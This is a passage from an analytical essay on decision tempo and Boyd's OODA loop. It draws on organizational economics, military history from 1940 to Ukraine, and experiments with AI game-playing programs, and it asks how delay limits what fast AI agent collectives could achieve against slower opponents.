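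Outside delay also affects throughput and response time differently. In the illustrative cycle, the agents work for 0.4 hours and wait for 4. If they start other projects while they wait, they can keep 11 under way and finish one every 0.4 hours. People who overlap their projects finish one every 20 hours. The agents therefore complete 50 times as many cycles as people, but each cycle is only 5.5 times as fast.

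This requires projects that don't depend on each other's results, and enough suppliers or laboratories to serve them all. Then an opponent could face 50 times as many new problems as it creates, so its backlog would grow even if each of the agents' actions involved a four-hour wait. But the agents would still react to something new only 5.5 times as fast as the opponent.

### What economists know about delay

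Economists have studied how delay limits the size of firms. In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993), Radner treated managers as information processors with limited capacity. He judged a firm by how many managers it needs and how long it takes from receiving information to carrying out the resulting decision. Van Zandt explains in *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem* (1994) that every message in Radner's model uses one more processing cycle. Dividing the work among more managers therefore saves time but requires more labour.

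In an example from Meagher, Orbay and Van Zandt's *Hierarchy Size and Environmental Uncertainty* (2001), one manager who can read and add one figure per period needs ten periods to add ten figures. Two managers can do it in six, by adding five figures each and then having one add the other's total to their own. By the formula for the fastest hierarchies, ten figures take at least five periods, however many managers the firm hires. Doubling the number of figures adds one period to this minimum, so a thousand figures take 11 periods and a million take 21.

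This is far better than Gunther's pairwise exchange, and it suggests that a well-organized collective could be very large without becoming very slow. But it works because 500 figures can be reduced to one total without losing anything needed for the sum. A report on 500 changes to a program may be useless to another agent if it leaves out the details. So how well agents summarize for each other may matter more than how fast they exchange messages.

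Van Zandt also shows why an organization might delegate even if communication is free. In his model, a central office that divides resources among 1,024 shops acts on information that is 14 periods old. If the firm adds 32 divisions of 32 shops each, a division can act on information that is 9 periods old, but the central office's information is then 18 periods old and the firm does about 4 per cent more work. All the managers in the model have instant access to all the data, so the divisions are faster only because they have less to add up before acting. AI agents with perfect communication would benefit in the same way.

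A firm can't always avoid delay by copying a small, fast unit many times. Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, point out that each copy would forecast only its own market. If the firm needs one decision about total output, somebody has to combine the forecasts, and by then the information is older than a small firm's would be. In a 1996 version, they add that a manager reading a subordinate's report can't process current data at the same time. Ten groups of 98 agents would therefore produce ten times as much as one group only if nobody had to merge their work into a single plan.

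But delay doesn't necessarily get worse as an organization grows. A large firm can combine a detailed but old analysis with a few fresh reports, and Van Zandt and Radner identify conditions under which larger firms then do better. Van Zandt (1999) concludes in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing as a Model of Organizations* that an organization working in real time has no single measure of delay. Storr held a similar view of armies.

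#### What faster members change

Meagher and colleagues also treat faster processing as equivalent to a calmer world, since less changes during each step. In their simplest model, the managers estimate a changing quantity by averaging *n* imperfect reports. The average error is

1/*n* + *v* log₂ *n*

where *v* measures how much the world changes in one step and each report has an error of 1. The first part shrinks as the managers use more reports, and the second grows because the reports get older while they add them up.

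If *v* is 0.1, the best choice is 8 reports, which takes three steps and gives an error of 0.43. If the managers become ten times faster, *v* falls to 0.01. They should then use 64 reports, which takes six steps, each a tenth as long as before, and the error falls to 0.08. The group decides five times as fast as before and far more accurately. Someone who only timed the group would conclude that coordination had removed half of the tenfold speed advantage, although the group had chosen to give up that half for better information. Measurements of overhead in groups of AI agents therefore need to include the quality of the results.

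Faster members may also change who should decide. In *Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation* (2002), Van Zandt finds that faster managers favour larger and more centralized organizations, while a faster-changing environment favours smaller ones that delegate more. In the model, an office's information loses a fixed share of its value in each period before the office acts. If the loss is 5 per cent per period, information that is 20 periods old keeps 36 per cent of its value. Managers who are 50 times faster would act on the same information when it is only 0.4 periods old and still has 98 per cent of its value.

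By this reasoning, an AI collective 50 times faster than its human opponents is like a firm in a very calm market, and can let a strong centre decide. The people are in a market that changes faster than their headquarters can follow, so they would have more reason to delegate. This counts against the idea that a fast AI collective would be an extreme form of decentralized force. If both sides are equally fast collectives, the world also changes 50 times as fast, and old information is again worth 36 per cent of its full value.

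Van Zandt marked the 2002 paper as preliminary and incomplete, and a few of its proofs rely partly on numerical tests. The limited evidence also looks unfavourable at first. Van Zandt and Radner report that Brynjolfsson and colleagues linked information technology to smaller firms, and that Brynjolfsson and Hitt found more of it in firms that delegated more. Van Zandt and Radner suggest that computers may have sped up the firms' competitors too, so that markets sped up along with managers. That may well be right, but without a measure of how fast the markets changed, it could explain almost any result.

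## Historical campaigns as evidence for tempo

Boyd picked his historical cases to fit a pattern, so most of them can't test it. One slide is more useful because it lists failed blitzkrieg campaigns as well as successful ones. Boyd gave only their places and dates. The last column below adds some well-known circumstances that could help explain each result without reference to tempo.

| Campaign | Boyd's verdict | Other circumstances |
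|---|---|---|
| Poland, 1939 | Success | Stronger attacker; Soviet invasion from the east |
| France, 1940 | Success | Surprise; best Allied units elsewhere |
| Balkans, 1941 | Success | Much stronger attacker |
| Russia, 1941 | Success | Surprise |
| North Africa, 1941–42 | Success | Supply difficulties on both sides |
| Russia, summer 1942 | Success | Heavy German air support |
| Russia, February–March 1943 | Success | Soviet columns overextended |
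| Advance through France, 1944 | Success | Allied command of the air; weeks of attrition beforehand |
| Manchuria, 1945 | Success | Surprise; defenders had lost their best units |
| Middle East, 1967 | Success | Egyptian air force destroyed on the first day |
| Czechoslovakia, 1968 | Success | Czechoslovak army did not fight |
| Middle East, 1973 | Success | Surprise by Egypt and Syria; later, American supplies for Israel |
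| Russia, winter 1941–42 | Failure | Cold, distance, fresh Soviet divisions |
| Russia, autumn and winter 1942–43 | Failure | Long flanks and supply lines |
| North Africa, 1942 | Failure | Fuel shortage; stronger opponent |
| Russia, summer 1943 | Failure | Defenders forewarned and dug in |
| Ardennes, winter 1944–45 | Failure | Surprise, but little fuel and a stronger opponent |

The German army fought seven of the twelve successful campaigns and all five of the failures. Boyd attributed the successes mainly to decentralized command built around a main effort, helped by good mobile radios and a light supply tail. But the Germans used much the same methods at Stalingrad as in France, so the methods alone can't explain why some campaigns succeeded and others failed. Boyd might have answered that the later German army was slower because it had lost many experienced officers and Hitler had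 taken over more of the decisions. That may be true, but the list has no cycle times to check it against.

Surprise doesn't separate the two groups cleanly either. The Soviet command expected the attack of summer 1943, but the Ardennes offensive failed even though it took the Allies by surprise. Spinney points out in Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* that the surprise was complete because the Germans had organized the offensive over secure land lines that the Allies couldn't intercept.

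Distance and supply explain the outcomes rather better. In Poland, France and the Balkans, the attackers reached their objectives before their vehicles and fuel gave out, but in Russia they didn't. This fits the earlier point that a fast attacker has to break the opponent before needing to rest, which is easier in a small country.

Whether a campaign counts as a success or a failure also depends on where Boyd ended it. He counted the German offensive in Russia in 1941 twice, as a success for its advance and as a failure for its defeat outside Moscow that winter. According to Slightly East of New, his "Russia, summer 1942" is the battle for the Kerch peninsula in Crimea. If so, his list of successes leaves out the much larger German advance that summer, which ended at Stalingrad.

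Boyd thought historians had overlooked the Soviet campaign in Manchuria. In August 1945 the Soviet Union attacked Japan's Kwantung Army on three fronts with more than 5,000 tanks, and the fighting was over in 11 days. The Japanese hadn't expected an attack before the spring of 1946. Hiro Katsura, a Japanese officer whose comments Slightly East of New published, agrees with Boyd that this mismatch between what the Japanese expected and what happened paralysed their decision-making. He also writes that the army had sent most of its elite units to the Pacific, and that the remaining troops were undertrained and short of ammunition and fuel. An army in that state might well have lost to a slower attacker too.

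Many surrounded Japanese units fought to the last, and many officers still argued for fighting on after their commander had announced Japan's defeat and the order to disarm. Boyd's theory predicts that the army would have collapsed instead.

### Sabres and MiGs over Korea

The OODA loop should work best in a dogfight, where each pilot runs only one loop. The statistic that the theory's supporters quote most comes from the Korean War. In 1978 Boyd told an audience that American F-86 Sabres had shot down about 11 Soviet-built MiG-15s for each Sabre lost. That ratio was surprising because the MiG could fly faster and higher, and climb and accelerate better.

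Boyd attributed the anomaly to two features of the Sabre. Its bubble canopy let the pilot see more, so he could observe and orient sooner. Its hydraulic controls, which Boyd compared to power steering, let him switch quickly from one maneuver to another. On this account, the American pilots completed their loops faster than their opponents could.

Later estimates of the kill ratio, collected in Robinson's *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, have shrunk the anomaly. Kenneth Werrell put the ratio at 8.2 to 1, Douglas Dildy and Warren Thompson at about 5.8 to 1, and Thomas Cleaver at between 1.1 and 1.5 to 1. One reason for the drop is that by 1952 the US Air Force was accepting gun-camera film as proof of a kill even if the MiG didn't visibly go down. Robinson, an Australian army historian and one of Boyd's harshest critics, admits that he repeated the 10 to 1 figure in his own book two years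 earlier, before another historian corrected him. An official account, the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *MiG Alley*, still gives a ratio of about 8 to 1, which it credits to better-trained pilots.

Robinson probably understates the Sabres' advantage in concluding that they did only slightly better than the MiGs. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, Sabre pilots claimed about 800 MiGs. Soviet sources admit to losing 309 to Sabres and Chinese archives record 224 such losses, a total of 533 before counting North Korea's, which a defector guessed were at least 100. The US Air Force says it lost 224 Sabres from all causes, 110 of them to enemy action.

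Even if MiGs had shot down all 224 of those Sabres, the ratio would be 2.4 to 1. Cleaver's highest figure would require the Americans to have lost about 355 Sabres to MiGs. If we add the defector's guess and count only the 110, the ratio is about 5.8 to 1. So the Sabres probably had a substantial advantage, but only about half as large as the one Boyd set out to explain, or less.

The quality of the MiG pilots made a large difference. Dildy and Thompson estimate that Sabres shot down 1.4 MiGs for each Sabre lost against two elite Soviet divisions, but about nine against everyone else. The MiG's canopy and controls were the same in both cases. In early 1952 the Soviets replaced the two elite divisions with inexperienced ones and left no veterans to teach them.

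Some of the later improvement could have come from the Sabre's hydraulic controls, as Boyd thought, and not just from training. The F-86A, the common early model, had less responsive controls than the later E and F models. Separating the effects of training and the aircraft would require comparing early and late Sabres against opponents of the same quality, which can't be done with the single overall ratio that Boyd's supporters used.

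Many of the MiGs were lost outside dogfights. Some went into uncontrollable spins at very high speed, and a 1955 study found many "kills" in which the American pilot had never opened fire. Sabres also waited above the enemy's airfields, and the Russian historian Igor Seidov attributes almost half the losses of the two replacement divisions between January and August 1952 to attacks during take-off or landing. Robinson argues that these ambushes have nothing to do with OODA loops, which is a little too strong, since Boyd's later theory easily accommodated surprise and good timing. But a pilot shot down while taking off or landing hasn't lost a contest of moves and countermoves, which is what the Korean example was supposed to demonstrate.

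Other circumstances helped the Sabres or weaken the comparison. The Soviet government was hiding its part in the war and barred its pilots from crossing the coast, so damaged Sabres could escape out to sea. The MiGs' main job was to stop bombers, so a MiG pilot who avoided the Sabres and reached the bombers had done well, but kill ratios don't measure that. In the Air War College report *MIG Operations in Korea*, Taylor accepts the 10 to 1 ratio but still cites the Americans' combat experience and excellent gunsight.

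Boyd's own experience gave him little reason to doubt the ratio. He arrived in Korea in late March 1953, when the Americans had many more Sabres and the remaining Soviet pilots were avoiding fights. But a year earlier, the American ace James Jabara had told a British audience that the two sides were shooting down about equal numbers of each other's jets.

### The Meuse, May 1940

The German victory over France has probably influenced doctrine more than Korea has. HistoryNet traces the American ambition to "get inside the decision cycle" of a slower opponent to this campaign more than to any other. German armoured divisions came through the wooded hills of the Ardennes, where the French expected no major attack, and crossed the river Meuse at Sedan on 13 May. A week later the Germans reached the Channel and cut off the best Allied troops, who had gone north into Belgium.

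At 7 p.m. on 13 May, General Lafontaine, who commanded the French division at Sedan, received two infantry regiments and two battalions of light tanks for a counterattack. He gave the order to attack nine hours later, at about 4 a.m. Weapons and Warfare describes the delay as fatal, because the German bridgehead was extremely vulnerable that evening. It blames the French doctrine of "methodical battle", in which commanders moved infantry, tanks and artillery forward in carefully planned steps.

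This episode fits Boyd's theory about as closely as a campaign can. The Germans were briefly vulnerable, the French had the means to exploit it, and a slow decision wasted the chance. But the delay may have been partly a result of the French collapse as well as a cause of it. That evening many of Lafontaine's soldiers fled from around Bulson after rumours of German tanks, which hadn't yet crossed the river. His men were mostly older reservists, and German aircraft had bombed them for hours. Any general whose artillerymen and signallers were running away would have taken a long time to organize an attack, whatever doctrine he had learned.

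The panic is good evidence that a division can stop functioning before it has lost most of its soldiers, but weaker evidence that tempo was the cause. Boyd might have counted the rumours as the kind of confusion a fast attacker creates, while a sceptic could say that hours of bombing would frighten badly trained troops even if the ground attack that followed were slow.

Further north, at Dinant, the French were slow for different reasons. An armoured division under General Bruneau received its orders late, set off at 1 p.m. and then met columns of refugees on the roads. By the next morning its tanks were low on fuel, and the fuel lorries took several hours to arrive because Bruneau had put them at the back of his columns. Rommel's tanks found two battalions of heavy French tanks still refuelling. Most of the delay arose outside Bruneau's decision-making. Even if he had decided instantly,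 he would have had to wait for the fuel, though a better decision the day before would have put the lorries nearer the front.

The French high command also misread what kind of war it was in. According to Weapons and Warfare, French commanders were sure that the German breakthrough would lose momentum and allow them to plug the gap, because breakthroughs in the First World War had always slowed down as troops tired and supplies fell behind. This was a reasonable lesson, but it made haste look unnecessary, so the French were slow partly because of their orientation.

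The Germans' fast decisions at Sedan owed a lot to extensive planning beforehand. Guderian, who commanded the corps there, recalled after the war that he had little time to write orders for the crossing. His staff took the orders from an earlier war game and changed the dates and times.

Guderian also took a risk he didn't know about when he turned most of his tanks west towards the Channel, because the French were gathering about 300 tanks to the south of the bridgehead. According to an account on Weapons and Warfare, he would hardly have broken out so early had he guessed how strong they were. He acted fast on incomplete information, and it worked because the French failed to use those tanks in time. Against a quicker opponent, the same decision might now be considered reckless.

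Karl-Heinz Frieser, who wrote the official German history of the 1940 campaign, argues in *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (2013) that German victory wasn't inevitable and that both armies had sound plans and solid military systems. His definition of blitzkrieg, reproduced in Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940 Accident or Design*, includes surprise and speed as means to confuse the enemy, so he gives Boyd's mechanism a real role. But HistoryNet also describes the victory as improbable, and if that is right, the campaign is a poor guide to what happens when a fast army attacks a slow one.

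### Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began 25 years after Boyd died, so he couldn't have picked it to fit his theory. In February 2022 Russian forces attacked from several directions at once and landed airborne troops at Hostomel airport, near Kyiv, on the first day. Russian planners seem to have assumed that the government would fall within days. When the Ukrainians fought back, long Russian columns stalled on the roads north of Kyiv, and by early April Russia had withdrawn from the area. The Russians had moved quickly but badly misjudged how Ukraine would react, and their junior leaders had little freedom or preparation to adapt when the plan failed.

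The Ukrainian attack near Kharkiv in September 2022 seems to fit Boyd's theory much better. Ukraine had talked openly about an offensive around Kherson, in the south, and Russia had moved many of its better units there. Ukrainian forces then broke through a thin line in the northeast and reached the supply centres of Kupiansk and Izium within about a week. Russian troops abandoned large quantities of equipment. They seem to have lost the ability to act together before they had lost most of their soldiers, as Boyd's theory requires. However, a thinly held line is easier to break at any tempo, so speed may not be the only reason the attack succeeded.

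The campaign for Kherson that autumn is a useful comparison because the same two armies fought it at almost the same time. Ukraine advanced slowly and used long-range rockets to damage the bridges that supplied the Russians west of the Dnipro river. In November the Russians withdrew across the river in fairly good order, and Ukraine regained the only regional capital that Russia had captured since February. Speed may have made the difference between a rout and an orderly retreat, but both approaches recovered a great deal of territory.

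After that the front moved slowly. In the summer of 2023 Ukraine attacked towards the Sea of Azov through deep minefields and prepared defences, and advanced only a few kilometres in most places. By then both sides were using drones to watch the front almost continuously, and could often find and hit a vehicle within minutes. Individual drone teams and gun crews now acted very soon after seeing a target, but the armies as a whole made little progress.

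The theory can explain some of this, since neither side gains if both shorten their cycles equally. Short cycles at the lowest levels also make it dangerous to gather the large forces a breakthrough needs, which can slow the war at higher levels. But hardly anyone would have predicted this result from the claim that the faster side wins. A commander has to ask which level of the force is fast, as Storr's criticism of the loop implied, and whether that level's actions are large enough to matter.

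Surprise was still possible in August 2024, when Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region and quickly took roughly 1,000 square kilometres. The Russian command was slow to react, but by the spring of 2025 it had brought in enough troops to recover nearly all of that land. Russia could tolerate the delay because losing the territory for several months didn't stop it from fighting elsewhere.

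### The dispute over Boyd's history

Robinson also argues, in his 2021 book *The Blind Strategist*, that Boyd relied on German generals who wrote self-serving memoirs after the war, and on Basil Liddell Hart, a British theorist who tried to claim credit for the ideas behind blitzkrieg. According to a review of the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Robinson believes that American maneuver warfare turned out in practice to be simply attrition.

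Robinson's most serious evidence comes from conferences in 1979 and 1980, where Boyd and his allies questioned two of those generals, Balck and Mellenthin. The generals contradicted many of the ideas Boyd's group brought with them, on subjects from mission tactics to the contrast between maneuver and attrition. Robinson accuses Boyd of ignoring their answers and so deceiving his later audiences.

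Reviewers disagree about how sound the charge is. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Blind Strategist* welcomes the book as important revisionist work. *Opportunity Lost* (2021), a review by Brown, the Marine officer who later edited Boyd's briefings with Osinga, calls the chapters on military history the book's strongest part but rejects Robinson's conclusions about Boyd. Robinson's case relies on a 1978 version of "Patterns of Conflict" that predates the conferences. Boyd's archive holds 33 versions of its slides, including several later ones, and 44 versions of his other briefings, all from after 1980.

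Brown also quotes a recording from about 1986 in which Boyd dismissed Liddell Hart's book as "a lot of garbage". In a 1989 briefing, Boyd mentioned Liddell Hart only six times and Clausewitz 46 times. This largely refutes the idea that Boyd accepted Liddell Hart's work uncritically.

Brown is less convincing on the German generals. He shows that Robinson hasn't proved deliberate deception, but he doesn't show that Boyd changed his mind after hearing Balck and Mellenthin. In his August 1987 slides, Boyd still relied on General Blumentritt for his account of German command and still concluded that the Germans had repeatedly operated inside their opponents' loops. He could have kept using weak evidence for years in good faith because it fit so well with his other beliefs.

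In the early 1980s Roger Spiller, a historian at the US Army's Combat Studies Institute, sent Boyd a critique that is now in Boyd's papers. It described air combat over Korea as the foundation of the OODA loop and mentioned classified information that might undermine the data. Boyd wrote "No" in the margin and added that the loop had come from flight tests of two prototype fighters, the YF-16 and YF-17. Brown reproduces the note and treats the Korean origin story as a myth.

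Where Boyd got his idea is a separate question from what evidence supports it. Boyd was the best authority on the first, but Robinson shows that Korea was the most prominent example in Boyd's 1978 briefing. Boyd stopped quoting a kill ratio during the 1980s but kept telling audiences that the loop explained why the Sabre was the better aircraft. Without Korea, the flight tests remain a source of the idea, but they compared prototypes in peacetime and can't show that faster decisions win battles.

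### How often speed decides, and how much it adds

A good case history can show *how* slowness did harm. On the morning of D-Day in 1944, the German generals needed Hitler's permission to move their tanks against the landings. Larry Kummer, a writer on military affairs, gives a timeline in a post on Slightly East of New. The first call came at about 6 a.m., Hitler heard the news at roughly noon, and he released the tanks sometime that afternoon, though accounts differ on the details. Kummer thinks this command structure helped the Allies more than the deception plan Spinney had used as his example.

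The sequence shows that having to ask permission did real harm, but it doesn't show how much. If the tanks had set off at noon, they would have driven in full daylight under Allied aircraft, and Kummer admits that we can only guess what would have happened. The same is true of Lafontaine's nine hours. A prompt counterattack might have thrown the Germans back across the Meuse, or his frightened reservists might have run into the German infantry in the dark and achieved nothing.

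Boyd listed 17 campaigns that he considered blitzes, and 12 of them, or about 70 per cent, succeeded. Adding more blitzes to the list wouldn't show whether tempo helped. For that, we would need to know how often slower attackers won under similar conditions. If they also won 70 per cent of the time, tempo made no difference to the result, and if they won 40 per cent, it might have made a large one.

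The way people choose cases can also inflate the success rate of fast attacks. Suppose there were 40 fast attacks, of which half succeeded. If historians write about 16 of the successes, because they were spectacular, but only four of the failures, a reader will find that fast attackers won 80 per cent of the time. Studying those 20 cases more carefully won't correct the figure, because the error comes from leaving out the others.

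A better count would cover every campaign in some period, including the unremarkable ones. Researchers would estimate each side's tempo from the times on orders and reports before looking at who won, and would also record troop numbers, surprise, air power and supply. They could then estimate how often the faster side won. They still couldn't separate the effect of speed from that of the advantages that tend to come with it, because nobody has randomly assigned which side's orders would be delayed.

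## Experiments with pilots, game players and command staffs

An experimenter, unlike a historian, can slow one side down while keeping everything else the same. This is easy in video games, where a programmer can delay one player's controls without changing the weapons, the map or the opponent.

*ROAR* (2026), a benchmark for AI models in multiplayer shooting games, tested the effect of delay by slowing the responses of a model run on the researchers' own computers. The slowed model shot less accurately, killed fewer opponents, died sooner and was hit by a larger share of the shots aimed at it. Only the delay had changed, so this is clean evidence that cycle time matters, but it comes from a game in which a good decision about where to shoot is worthless once the target has moved.

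The same researchers also gave a stronger model more kinds of information about the game. This improved its play when the game paused for each response, but not when the game ran in real time, with steps of 250 milliseconds, apparently because the model took longer to respond. So the delay from better deliberation can cancel out the improvement in decisions, an effect that none of the combat equations included.

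### When a reaction is fast enough

Faster reactions may help only when they cross certain thresholds. In a fighting game, a player whose reaction delay is shorter than the time a kick takes to land can see it coming and block it, while a slower player has to guess. Against a kick that takes 15 frames, cutting the delay from 18 frames to 12 lets the player block reliably, but cutting it further to 8 gives no extra benefit against that kick.

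*FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark built on a simple fighting game, compares an agent trained with no delay with one trained with a 12-frame delay. The agent without delay won more often against an opponent that moved at random, but it was ineffective against one that stood still. The delayed agent beat the motionless opponent almost every time. The agent without delay may have learned to punish other players' mistakes but never learned to start an attack. Both opponents were weak, so these results don't show which agent would win a serious match.

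The best test of *tempo* comes from StarCraft II, a game in which two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's bases without taking turns. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, a program from the AI company DeepMind that is normally limited to 22 actions in any five seconds. DeepMind also trained versions with other limits and rated each one over 11,000 games. The last column below shows each version's chance of beating the one with the normal limit, calculated from the ratings with the standard chess formula.

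| Limit on actions | Rating | Implied chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of normal | 1,145 | 9% |
| 25% | 1,419 | 33% |
| 50% | 1,536 | 49% |
| Normal | 1,540 | 50% |
| 200% | 1,411 | 32% |
| No limit | 1,392 | 30% |

Players limited to a tenth of the normal action allowance performed much worse, but those with half of it performed almost as well as normal. Surprisingly, versions allowed more actions than normal also did worse. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that these versions may have spent their training refining how they controlled units in combat instead of learning a variety of strategies. If so, the table shows the effect of speed on learning, and removing the limit from a fully trained AlphaStar might well have helped it. The comparison also used a single map and a shortened training run, which might not have given the unlimited version time to catch up.

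The full version of AlphaStar outranked 99.8 per cent of ranked human players without acting unusually often. Playing as one of the game's three races, it averaged 183 effective actions a minute against 174 for people, and its peak rate was well below theirs. It wasn't especially quick to react to surprises either. According to Vinyals and colleagues, it took about 110 milliseconds to act on each observation, and it set the time of its next observation in advance, on average 370 milliseconds later.

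Counting actions makes the comparison between AlphaStar and human players look fairer than it is, because a program doesn't misclick. An earlier version of AlphaStar beat two top professionals, and many people attributed this to superhuman speed and accuracy. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* accepts most of that explanation but warns that raw action counts can't establish it, because they ignore mouse accuracy and don't separate combat actions from routine ones. Google DeepMind (2019) reports that the later version had stricter limits and had to view the map through a movable camera, as people do.

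The evidence from Dota 2, a game for two teams of five, is harder to interpret. An early version of OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, reacted in 82.5 milliseconds on average, according to The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018). OpenAI later slowed it to about 200 milliseconds, close to the 250 or so a person needs to respond to something they see. At roughly that speed, it lost to professional teams in August 2018 and beat the world champions in 2019. Faster reactions can't explain the improvement, but several months of extra training could, and the opponents and some of the rules also changed.

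Critics quoted in *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) still thought the program had an unfair advantage. Even with a delay of 200 milliseconds, it interrupted spells and combined its characters' powers in ways that seemed impossible for people. The human reaction time of 250 milliseconds applies to someone waiting for one signal. In a battle between ten characters, a person first has to find the signal on a crowded screen. The program received the whole situation as data, so although its reaction time was close to a human's, it had much less work to do to orient itself.

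### What faster players do differently

People differ in how fast they act, and video games can record those differences exactly. For *Video Game Telemetry as a Critical Tool* (2013), Thompson, Blair and colleagues collected one StarCraft II game from each of 3,360 players in seven leagues, from the lowest league to full-time professionals. They measured how long each player took to give a first order after moving the view to a new part of the map, and the average was about 0.72 seconds. This delay roughly measures Boyd's whole cycle on a tiny scale, since the player has to see what is there, make sense of it, choose and act.

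The researchers tested how well this delay and 14 other measures distinguished players two leagues apart. The delay was one of the two best predictors in four of the five comparisons. It ranked fourth in the other, between Diamond league players and professionals, where actions per minute and the use of keyboard shortcuts were more informative. Players in the lowest league typically took five seconds to look at a place, give their orders and move on. Professionals took about half as long, though they gave roughly as many orders at each place.

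Some of the experts' speed seems to come from routine work that no longer needs a decision. Players have to keep producing workers throughout the game. Their speed at this helped to distinguish the lower leagues from one another, but not Diamond players from professionals. Thompson and colleagues think that good players do this automatically and can attend to other things. In Boyd's sketch, an arrow for this runs from orientation to action, bypassing decision.

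The study can't establish that a short delay *causes* players to win. A player who knows what to do will give the first order sooner and will also win more games, even if the fraction of a second saved is worthless. Most of the 15 measures concern how players use the controls, and they include little about whether a player chose a good strategy. Using all 15, the researchers could tell Gold players from Diamond players 79 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for always guessing the larger league, so judgement could still matter a great deal.

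### Pilots who never saw the attacker

The US military ran large air combat tests in the late 1970s and early 1980s, mainly to study the effects of weapons and numbers. The results instead drew attention to *situation awareness*, which means knowing where everyone in the fight is, what they are doing and where they will be next. This is close to what Boyd meant by an accurate orientation.

In the ACEVAL test, American crews fought mock battles over an instrumented range in Nevada. A Blue side with F-14s and F-15s faced a Red side with F-5s, small fighters that stood in for the Soviet MiG-21. Across 360 valid engagements, the planners varied the number of aircraft on each side and which side started with better help from ground radar. Lieutenant Colonel Dvorchak, who worked on the analysis, concluded that human interactions had influenced the results five times as much as these variables.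 In AIMVAL, a companion test of missile designs with 540 engagements, small advantages in equipment tended to disappear as opponents adapted.

Blue crews had to identify their targets by eye before firing, which made their long-range missiles less useful. A larger test, begun in 1981, removed this restriction in half of its standard trials. Crews from ordinary units fought more than 1,200 engagements in simulators, and Blue had a new radar-guided missile, the AMRAAM. The missile improved Blue's overall results, but situation awareness was the most important single factor in who won.

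The experimenters didn't control which crews were aware and which were confused, so a skilled crew may have been both more aware and better at everything else. The tests also don't show whether the more aware pilots made their decisions sooner, but they do weaken the idea that a faster or better-armed aircraft is enough by itself.

Combat records support the same conclusion. American analysts reconstructed 112 engagements from the last 13 months of the air war over North Vietnam. Of the crews on both sides who lost their aircraft, 81 per cent either didn't know about the attack or noticed it too late to defend themselves. More than a fifth of the losing crews noticed just before the missile or shells hit, and a shorter decision cycle might have saved some of them. But up to about 60 per cent never noticed the attack, so a slower decision cycle doesn't explain their losses.

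The 81 per cent figure covers only the losers, and it is rarely compared with how often surviving crews were unaware of nearby enemies. If survivors were unaware just as often, awareness made no difference. If pilots were unaware in only 20 per cent of dangerous encounters, being unaware made a loss about 17 times as likely. The second possibility seems much closer to the truth, but nobody can calculate the size of the effect without data on the survivors.

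According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Constant of Air Combat*, the analyst John Stillion thinks speed and agility were critical until the mid-1960s, while pilots had to maneuver close enough to use guns. Boyd developed his ideas about fast transients from that kind of fighting. Longer-ranged missiles would reduce the value of quick turns, but not the value of knowing where the enemy is.

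In August 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set an AI program from the company Heron Systems against an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator, and the program won all five dogfights. It could aim and adjust extremely quickly, but it also received its opponent's exact position at every moment, so it avoided the problem of locating the enemy, which had led most of the Vietnam crews to lose their aircraft. It also favoured head-on gun attacks, which safety rules forbid in training. The contest would have been a better test of whether fast decisions were enough if the program had needed to search the sky with real sensors.

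In 2023 AI software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board, in close-range fights against an F-16 flown by a human. DARPA presented the flights as a demonstration that such software could fly safely and didn't publish who won, so the flights provide no evidence about the value of speed.

### Sharing information in groups

In larger air battles, crews also have to agree on who attacks whom. In one four-against-four practice fight during ACEVAL, all eight aircraft were out after one minute and 52 seconds. Blue had failed to target two Red fighters at the start. Billy Sparks, a former combat pilot who worked on several of these tests, said he had never seen a group of four or more divide up its targets perfectly. He thought crews were only about a third as good at it as they believed.

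The Joint Tactical Information Distribution System is a data link that shows each pilot where friends and enemies are and which targets the other pilots on their side have chosen. F-15s with the link beat F-15s without it by four to one or better, with radar aircraft supporting both sides. The pilots with the link exchanged more information than their opponents, but much of it appeared as symbols on a display, so they didn't have to stop and ask for it. That fits the earlier conclusion that removing waits matters more than reducing the number of messages. If both sides had the link, the advantage would depend on the pilots again.

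Sharing information takes more effort when people have to read what they receive. Researchers have studied this with ELICIT, an online game in which a group tries to identify the attackers, target, place and time of a fictional terrorist attack. According to the International C2 Institute's *Experimental Laboratory for Investigating Collaboration, Information-sharing, and Trust*, no player receives enough information to solve the problem alone. The standard version has 17 players and 68 short facts. In the hierarchical version, a coordinator oversees four teams, each with a leader and one of the four details to work out. In the "edge" version, nobody is in charge and anyone may share with anyone else.

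Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in California reported that edge groups did better than hierarchies on some tasks and by some measures. Other ELICIT studies found that groups that shared information more freely could cope with more complex missions. But in one set of experiments, the effect of trust depended on the group's structure, and high trust didn't reliably go with good performance, although Boyd would have expected it to. In another comparison, which used data from several countries, hierarchies and edge groups worked in broadly similar ways. The analysts thought this was partly because the game has a single fixed solution.

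The results might vary because sharing facts freely takes more reading but avoids waiting for leaders. Suppose each of 17 players starts with four facts. If everyone reads everyone else's, each player reads 64 facts, and the group does 1,088 readings in total. In a hierarchy that passes everything upwards, the four leaders each read 12 facts and the coordinator reads 64, which makes 112 readings. Free sharing therefore takes almost ten times as much reading, but it can still be quicker because everyone reads at the same time. At 15 seconds per fact, each member of the free group finishes in 16 minutes, while the coordinator finishes after 19 if the leaders read everything before passing it on.

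So freer sharing saves time but adds messages to read, and whether it is faster overall depends on how many facts there are and how many are useless. With ten times as many facts, all 17 players in the free group would need to read for 160 minutes. A hierarchy whose leaders discarded nine facts in ten would need about 46 minutes, provided the discarded facts were useless.

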